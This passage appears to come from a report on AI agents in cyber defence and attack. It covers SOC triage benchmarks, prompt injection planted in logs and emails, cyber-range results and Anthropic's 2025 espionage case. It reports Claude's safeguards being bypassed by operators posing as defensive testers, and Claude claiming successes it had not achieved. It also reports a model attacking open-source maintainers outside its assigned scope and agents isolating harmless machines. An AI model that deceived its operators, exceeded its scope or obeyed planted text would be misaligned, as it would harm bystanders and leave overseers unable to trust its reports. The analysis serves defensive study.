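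Some detection errors reach many organisations at once. In November 2025, Defender began flagging harmless activity by two standard Windows programs as malicious, apparently after a faulty update from Microsoft. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports repeated warnings and possible webcam failures. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that after another update, on 30 April 2026, Defender treated legitimate security certificates as malware. It quarantined some of them, which could stop computers from trusting genuine websites and programs. For about seven and a half hours on 2 September 2026, Defender flagged Google search links as dangerous, according to TechSpot. These errors were in Defender's ordinary detection, not in attack disruption, but a faulty update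 to attack disruption's detectors could spread in the same way.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The most damaging update of this kind came from CrowdStrike, a competitor whose Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent the sensors a small file of new detection rules that crashed Windows machines around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value there, and the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's checking program had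 approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The sensor loads early in startup, so many machines crashed again before they could receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

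No program had decided that these machines were compromised. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but the faulty rules were separate from them, and the file would have crashed a computer even on a network with no suspicious activity. The harm came from the sensor's high privileges and from the file reaching so many machines at once. An error in a program with fewer privileges would probably have stopped only that program. A gradual release would have limited the number of machines affected. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed and waited, 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped the release. CrowdStrike has since added release stages and given customers more control over when and where they receive such files. Microsoft likewise tests new disruption detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually.

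An autonomous defender has similar privileges and reach, and its decisions add another source of error. A gradual release protects customers only if somebody recognises the first failures. Crashed computers are obvious, but a wave of wrongful isolations could look like a successful defence against a large attack. The harm also depends on where and when the errors occur. A product with 99% average precision could wrongly isolate a thousand machines across the world over a year, which would be a nuisance, or a thousand in one hospital on one morning, which would be an emergency.

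### Tighter limits for critical systems

Isolating the wrong server can interrupt everyone's work, not just one person's, as is usual with a workstation. Microsoft therefore doesn't isolate servers automatically. According to trackr.live, on the most important servers, such as those that check logins, translate domain names or assign network addresses, Defender blocks only particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. This requires an accurate inventory, because a server that nobody has identified as critical may not get this narrower response.

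In a factory, power station or waterworks, network messages help control physical equipment. If a defender cuts off a controller, valves and pumps may stay at their last settings while operators can no longer see temperatures and pressures. A safety system may shut the process down, which can spoil material and take days to reverse. Many controllers are also too old to run protective software, so a defender has less evidence about them. Intruders seldom reach any one plant's controllers, so by Axelsson's calculation a larger share of the alarms there will be false.

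For these reasons, plant operators often give monitoring software only a copy of the network traffic, so it can raise alerts but can't block anything. Where they do allow automatic blocking, the safest place is usually the boundary between the office network and the plant, if the plant can run without the office. An engineer then approves any action that affects a controller, because the engineer may know that a particular pump must not stop. Enriquez's experiment suggests that an attacker who can't reach a controller might still trick the defender into disconnecting it, which is another reason to require approval.

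Waiting for the engineer gives an intruder more time. Operators can limit the delay by deciding in advance which connections they can safely lose, such as a supplier's remote access for maintenance, and letting the software cut those without waiting for approval.

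## Language-model agents in security operations centres

Microsoft Defender analyses every incident in a way its developers designed beforehand, whereas a language-model agent chooses what to look up about an alert. Security companies are building such agents for security operations centres, mainly for triage. Triage is the first check of each alert, in which an analyst either closes it or escalates it for closer investigation.

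### From an alert to a decision

Suppose a server sends a large amount of encrypted data to an outside address at night, and a monitoring rule raises an alert for possible data theft. The agent investigates much as it would the two-o'clock connection in the first section, using the result of each query to choose the next. It may check whether the same transfer happened on other nights. It then writes an account of events based on the results and closes the alert, escalates it, or, if it has the privileges, takes a containment action.

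*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes a manager's account of a language model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups. The model had no information about the backup schedule. An agent that could look up the schedule might have closed such alerts in seconds, so an agent's judgement depends heavily on which systems it can query.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a design that divides the work among several coordinated models, which query the logs and put the alert in context. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that also proposes how an attack might continue, discards possibilities that don't fit the network, and ranks containment actions partly by the harm they would do to the business. The system sends high-risk actions to a person for approval.

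### Empty searches and missed attacks

An agent can write a convincing report by rewording the alert, without investigating anything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls this "alert parroting", so its 794 test cases give credit only for evidence that was not in the alert. Finding such evidence was still difficult for the models of mid-2025. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), agents had to answer questions about intrusions by searching 57 tables of logs, and the best model scored 0.606 out of 1.

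In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on alert triage. They replayed four days of recorded logs that included an attack and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Each agent started with one alert, chose how to search the logs, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. All five designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

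The simplest design, which ran up to three searches before answering, missed 40% of the attack alerts. The more elaborate designs missed more. One that wrote questions to check its own answer missed 70%, although it processed more than six times as much text.

The agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, which could make up to five searches, dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30% when at least one search found something. If an agent searches the wrong hour or the wrong machine, the result will be empty whether or not there is an intruder, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the agent's belief. This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents dismissed alerts 1,148 times after finding no records, and 937 of those dismissals were correct.

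Asking agents to reconsider made their decisions worse overall. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, mostly without having found any new records. Another corrected 25 and reversed 132 right ones. The agents also searched no more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although only escalated alerts are sure to get a second look.

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA to correct these faults. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides between them or orders more searches. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3% of the attack alerts and escalated about 12 harmless ones.

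This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it sounds. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web server errors, which produced none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA. The script would be useless on a real website, where innocent visitors constantly cause these errors. AIDA's score therefore gives little idea of how it would handle attacks that resemble normal activity. AIDA's designers had also studied the other agents' mistakes on the same alerts.

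### Agents that contain too much

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested agents that could act as well as investigate. In each simulated incident, an attacker sent a fraudulent email, used a stolen password, spread to other machines and tried to steal data. The defending agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset users' accounts. Barnes ran four models on 40 incidents each. In the table below, the fourth column is the third divided by the second.

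| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of its interventions that included a wrong one | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes found that the models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but also acted against harmless targets. They took at least 45% of their containment actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target. Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint than the others, but most of its advantage came from doing nothing in 37.5% of incidents, all of which involved a real attack. When it acted, it acted against a harmless target about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 or Gemini 3.

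The scoring had a flaw similar to those in CAGE. A correct containment earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point, up to a limit. There was no separate penalty for letting the attacker continue. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, although Claude had the fewest incidents with a wrong containment. Barnes warns that a model could score well by trying every available action, so training on this score alone could teach an agent to act indiscriminately.

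Tsegai's agents dismissed too much, whereas Barnes's contained too much. The models differed, but the set-up probably mattered too. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use these tools. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent cautious in one role will be cautious in another. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better on both tests.

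### Prompt injection as a failure of perception

An intruder who falsifies a log can mislead any defender about the network. If the defender is a language-model agent, the intruder can also use the log to change what the agent tries to do. Ordinary computers have hardware that separates the instructions they run from the data they process, but a language model receives its operator's instructions, the alert and the text of a suspicious email as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that a model has no principled way to distinguish commands it should follow from text it should only examine. Training can make a model more likely to obey its operator, but does not guarantee that it will.

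A defending agent is unusually exposed because it cannot investigate without reading text that attackers wrote. This includes fraudulent emails, the names of malicious files and some of the text in logs.

Barnes planted instructions in every scenario and measured how often they influenced the agent's actions. Crude attempts to override the agent's orders succeeded in 0–7% of incidents, depending on the model, and complex or multilingual ones in 0–10%. Instructions that resembled normal security work succeeded most often, in 15–25% of incidents. Barnes counted an attempt as successful whenever the agent used a tool on a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. This may overstate the danger, because an agent that only searched the logs for a planted address would seem to count too.

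The defences are weak so far. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%. The team could tune its attacks to each defence. That is harder for an intruder who can't see how an agent responds, but a patient intruder may get many attempts.

A second model gives less protection against planted text than against ordinary mistakes, because it usually reads the same logs. AIDA's challenger, for example, sees the evidence the investigator collected. Planted text can also mislead a person who approves the agent's actions after reading only its summary, since the text may have shaped that summary. Limits outside the model are more dependable. Ordinary code can stop the agent from isolating a server whose name appears only in an email, or cap the number of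 accounts it may disable, whatever the model has read. The agent should also have no access to data it doesn't need. One security tester told Thurner and colleagues about a misconfigured AI assistant that revealed every employee's salary.

### What analysts delegate

Most analysts who use language models still make the decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one security operations centre asked GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31% of the questions were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, and only some of the analysts kept using the model regularly.

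Even using a model to write summaries has risks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working centre, cites a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read.

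Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners valued language models for summarising reports about new threats, drafting incident reports and explaining unfamiliar logs. Most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. Several found the models' answers too generic to be useful because the models had no information about the customer's systems.

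The practitioners disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst considered them too risky. Another thought delay was worse, since an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the work, including alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. All 25 practitioners had volunteered and had experience with language models, so they may be keener on the technology than most of their colleagues.

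### When people trust the agent too much

Over-reliance on an automated system can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server. It can also cause errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers call it disuse when people make too little use of a reliable system, often after false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this research because a language model that uses security software may have the same problem as a person when it has to decide how far to trust a tool that reports nothing wrong.

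The practitioners in Thurner's study rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, above invented answers and data leaks. They worried most about errors of omission, because an attack the model dismisses may go unnoticed. One manager expected staff to skip a review once because the model had been working well, then to skip it "again and again". A few practitioners admitted they didn't always check a model's answers. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision.

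Controlled experiments support part of this account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants were labelling data and had less reason to care about the result than an analyst would.

Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. Neither finding comes from an operations centre,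 where analysts may be tired after a night shift. The practitioners also pointed out that junior analysts gain the most from a model's help, but it takes an expert to spot its mistakes.

An agent's written explanation can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent account of a wrong conclusion is still persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. An agent's report should therefore link each statement to the log entry that supports it. Asking analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the agent's also reduces over-reliance, but the agent then saves them little time.

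### Adjusting autonomy to the work

*Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Roch, 2024), a study of security experts' views, uses a five-level scale of autonomy that runs from supporting a person's decision to full automation, much like McFarland's gradations.

In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues studied when an agent should move between levels of autonomy. They asked 103 people to respond to ten short scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response, and interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team could set the agent's autonomy for each stage of the work, based on how predictable the tasks are and how far formal procedures govern them. Under this approach, an agent might collect logs without approval after every alert, because the procedure is similar each time, but need approval to shut down a server during an unfamiliar attack.

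The principle is sensible, but the study measured people's opinions of such an agent, not how well they worked with one. Predictability is also only part of what matters. Wiping a computer may be a routine procedure, but if the agent picks the wrong computer, the data may be lost permanently. An agent that misjudges an attack may also misjudge which stage the team has reached, so a person or a fixed rule should make any change that gives the agent more freedom.

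### Approving every decision

The operations centre described in the previous section, where alerts were noisy, received at least 24,000 alerts a day. If staff spent 30 seconds approving an agent's decision on each one, the work would fill 25 eight-hour shifts every day. Thirty seconds is barely enough time to read the agent's account, and too little to check it against the logs. At this volume, staff would probably approve decisions without checking them, but the records would still show that a person had approved each one.

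The centre could review only the alerts that the agent escalated. If the agent wrongly escalated harmless alerts as rarely as AIDA did, about 12 in 1,022, then at 24,000 alerts a day it would produce about 280 false escalations and, at the rate of real attacks in that centre, two or three true ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about six shifts. The centre may have enough staff for that, but because real attacks are so rare, 99% of the escalations would be false, and the reviewers would soon expect each new one to be false.

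This arrangement also means that nobody checks the agent's dismissals, which include the attacks it missed. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that already works this way. When employees report suspicious emails, it closes the ones it judges harmless, and analysts never review them. In the trial, one group of analysts checked the whole queue, including the emails the agent would have closed.

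A centre could recheck a random sample of the alerts the agent dismisses, but this finds mistakes slowly. If the agent missed one attack a day and staff rechecked 1% of its dismissals, they would find a missed attack about once every hundred days. Staff could measure the miss rate much faster by planting harmless imitations of attacks among the alerts, if the agent couldn't tell them from real attacks.

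Containment actions are much rarer than alerts, so requiring human approval for them is more practical. The centre could let the agent isolate an ordinary laptop for ten minutes without asking, but require approval for actions on servers, deletions and any action that affects many accounts. A person who reviews five serious actions a day has time to examine the evidence and call the machine's owner. Kott's objection that people are too slow to intervene still applies to the fastest attacks, but the agent's first response to those can be temporary.

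### The UK's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to use agents to defend networks on a national scale. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published plans in July 2026 for a system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and "blue" agents would defend those networks in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents.

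Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six things the system would need:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on working networks
- agents that communicate securely but remain under each organisation's control
- agents that find and fix weaknesses on their own
- agents that share information between organisations to detect and contain intruders
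- automated scanning of important British networks for exposed weaknesses
- automated national measures, such as blocking known malicious domains

Some scanning of this kind already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a July plan to identify weaknesses and threats first and move towards automated repair later. The plan gave no timetable, although Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ had spoken in May of a system in operation within five years.

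The NCSC argues that the project is needed because AI is speeding up attacks. The agency says AI already lets attackers do some work, such as finding weaknesses, in minutes rather than weeks, and will soon let them launch fully autonomous attacks. Asokan (2026) reports in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* that, as of July, the agency had not detected an attack by a fully autonomous system.

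### Why defenders can't copy attackers

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) why defenders cannot simply use AI as attackers do. He begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's program either gets into a machine or doesn't, so an AI system can try again until it succeeds. Chismon argues that defence often has no such clear sign of success, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A quiet network may mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that the intruder is hiding.

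Attackers and defenders also face different consequences when an action fails. A failed attack may do nothing, but a failed defensive action can break the live system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it. To a company's board, an outage caused by a botched defence may look much like one caused by an attack, except that the board can confront the defenders directly.

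This argument is stronger for containment than for repairing software, because developers can test a patch before anyone installs it, as they can with patches from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. But such tests can't show whether the patch will break an old program that a hospital depends on. Cyber Shield's agents would face that problem if they repaired working networks themselves.

Cyber Shield could not work at the speed the NCSC wants if a person had to weigh every action. The agency therefore proposes to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising information about threats, and to judge each further step by five properties: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These properties distinguish actions that a single approval rule would treat alike. Isolating one laptop and blocking a domain across the country are equally easy to reverse, but isolating the laptop has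 little reach, while the block could disrupt thousands of organisations before it is lifted. Chismon accepts that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem, and advises organisations not to wait for it.

### Practitioners' doubts

Security specialists generally welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organisations could make good use of it. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio points out that many essential services run on old systems that their owners can't patch quickly. An agent may find a flaw in minutes, but the repair will take months if the machine can't be switched off. Adjej also doubts that public bodies could keep paying for AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asks who will deal with everything the agents find.

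Michael Jepson, who leads security testing at CybaVerse, argues that most intruders don't need sophisticated AI because they get in through weak passwords, missing login checks and badly configured systems. Agents could help find some of these weaknesses, but Jepson thinks many are failures of process that an agent wouldn't flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest task to be persuading government and private companies to share information that others can trust and act on.

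Sharing reports between organisations' agents would also allow one agent's mistake to spread. If an agent wrongly reports a harmless domain as malicious, every agent that trusts the report may block the domain within seconds. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately by planting text where one agent will read it. Each organisation could require its own evidence before acting on another's report, but this would lose some of the speed that connecting the agents is meant to provide.

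## Attack agents on test networks and in a 2025 espionage campaign

Attack agents are easier to test than defenders because, as Chismon points out, an attacker's program either gets into a machine or doesn't. Researchers test them on cyber ranges, purpose-built networks meant to keep attacks away from real systems. The most detailed public results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. In April 2026 a model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks for the first time. By December two models could take over a much better protected network in every run they finished.

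### How a range measures an attacker

The designers of a range decide where the attacker starts, what it must achieve, how to count partial progress, how much computing it may use, and whether anyone defends the network. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a success.

AISI's test range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers divided into four separate parts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The number of steps completed shows how far an agent got before it failed.

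Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and can't retry a failed step. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³². It would finish about 30% of its attempts at *p* = 0.963 and about 60% at *p* = 0.984, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation helps explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

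AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. The best model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

The Last Ones had no defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. An agent that can try every way in without being stopped will find one that works sooner than an attacker would on a defended network.

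### The first completed attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April result, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

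In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier report.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would score exactly 3 out of 10 about one time in six, and exactly 6 out of 10 about as often. Luck alone could therefore explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

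A 30% success rate is also more dangerous if the attacker can start again, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a test range use only computing time, but on a real network each one might alert the defenders.

AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks, each of which tests one or two skills. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, for a model to complete it in 80% of attempts with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview instead completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, though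 AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours, so the tasks were too easy to measure the model's limit.

### Zero Energy

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the new range, Zero Energy, tests whether a model can find its own way into a network whose designers did not plant a route for it. Security specialists reviewed the design, as they might for a real company.

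The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the company's offices, administrators and researchers each have a separate part of the network. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain control of the researchers' Windows computers and gave it no further guidance.

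AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

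An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect than the figure for the fastest run, which many headlines used.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. Even so, the result is far better than anything AISI had reported in the spring, on a harder network. A larger token budget probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

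The Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about how the network's protections behaved, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own software tools. In the first section's terms, the agents adapted their plans within the task while their policies stayed fixed. A defence that relies on recognising known tools will be less useful against an attacker that can write new ones during the attack.

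### Help that the models had

AISI tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, which make a model refuse some requests for help with hacking. The result measures what the models can do if those safeguards fail or someone removes them. It does not show what a member of the public could get the released model to do.

A misconfigured router also gave the agents more access than AISI intended. They could reach some internal services directly, without first taking over the company's outward-facing computers. AISI says the agents in effect started from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Many real intruders start that way, for example from an employee's infected laptop. The test is therefore still informative about what intruders can do once inside, but it is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network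 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting positions separately.

Automatic protection on Zero Energy's computers did not stop either Astra model. But there was no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI agents responded to alerts. The lack of response matters a great deal over 15 hours. In Microsoft's QNET example, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alerts. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of provoking a response that ends the attack. An agent that never fails at a step would then finish only 19% of its attacks. If the chance were 1%, it would finish 72%. AISI's results can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the test included no one to respond.

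Other conditions made the network easier to attack than many real ones. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, old systems or real employees. That gave the agents less to search but also removed weaknesses that intruders often use, such as employees who fall for fraudulent emails.

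AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. But the results are a floor only for the agent's skill, because an active defender on a live network could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

OpenAI's "Critical" safety threshold is for models with the most dangerous cyber abilities. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to treat both Astra models as Critical, since they show that the models can plan and complete such an attack.

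*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, was less emphatic. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy, with its setup error and missing protection, was less secure than Irregular's hardest targets. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so people can disagree about a rating that depends on the word.

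### What the score omits

Irregular also tested how well GPT-6 Astra avoided detection. The model scored 52% on these tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it scored 100% on simulated network attacks. Zero Energy did not measure detection avoidance, the skill that improved least. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of attack agents should include active defenders.

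A range score also barely measures an agent's conduct, meaning how it treats everything other than its target. If two agents reach the researchers' computers in 15 hours, they receive the same score even if one crashes a dozen other machines on the way. Nobody was using Zero Energy to run a payroll or treat a patient, so there were no bystanders to harm. The CAGE rewards had the same kind of gap.

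An agent that leaves a way into a network may help later intruders, even if its operator intended no lasting damage. RAND observed one model building on the progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money.

The score also doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its assignment. A company that hires security testers tells them which machines they may attack, and a tester who breaks into a supplier's network violates the agreement, and possibly the law, even if this leads to the target. AISI sensibly cut Zero Energy off from the internet, so the agents had little opportunity to leave the intended network. An owner therefore can't infer from a perfect score how the agent would behave with a wider connection.

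*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's post for the security company Socket, reports that the model violated its assigned scope in independent tests and attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI had praised the model for "respecting task boundaries". Both accounts could be right if the model usually respects its limits, but even a rare violation by an agent this capable can do serious harm. OpenAI's own tests had already led to harm at a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

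Testers could measure an agent's conduct on a range without much extra work. They could add a few machines that the agent is told to leave alone, simulate services that people depend on, and record every interruption. They would report these counts next to the success rate, because a single combined score would again require them to decide how many broken services a successful attack is worth.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

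In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a real espionage campaign carried out mostly by an AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

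According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The operators got past its safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. AISI's tests without safeguards are therefore more realistic than they may seem. Anthropic's monitoring did later uncover the campaign, and the company banned the accounts.

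Human operators made the most important decisions. Anthropic estimates that they stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take. Between those points, Claude worked largely alone. The figure of 80 to 90% measures Claude's share of the work, so it is a poor guide to who was in control.

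Claude also reported successes it had not achieved. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, so they lost some of the speed they had gained by using it. On a test network, the testers check whether the agent has reached its goal, so a false claim doesn't raise the agent's score. But the final score doesn't show how many false claims the agent made along the way.

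| | 2025 campaign | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 real organisations | One simulated company |
| Human decisions during the attack | Perhaps four to six critical ones | None |
| Safeguards | Deceived by the operators | Switched off |
| Defenders | Whatever each organisation had | Automatic protection only |
| Success | A small number of break-ins | 23 of 23 completed runs by the Astra models |

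In the 2025 campaign, an agent under human direction got into some real networks. Zero Energy shows that newer agents can complete a difficult attack without direction when nobody responds to it. Neither case is direct evidence of an agent that works alone against a defended network, which would be more dangerous than either.

### How much Anthropic published

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, for example, objected to the lack of indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file signatures and other traces that defenders use to check their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic named no victims. It also didn't publish the number of successful break-ins or the underlying records, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or check the estimate of Claude's share of the work. The company first said that the attack made thousands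 of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic had some good reasons for withholding details. Victims may not want publicity, and records of a working attack could help other attackers. The company also saw Claude's side of the campaign directly, which no victim could. But its estimate of Claude's share of the work may be too high, because it could see what the operators asked Claude to do but probably not the planning, checking and preparation they did elsewhere. If that work took many hours, the human share was larger than 10 to 20%.

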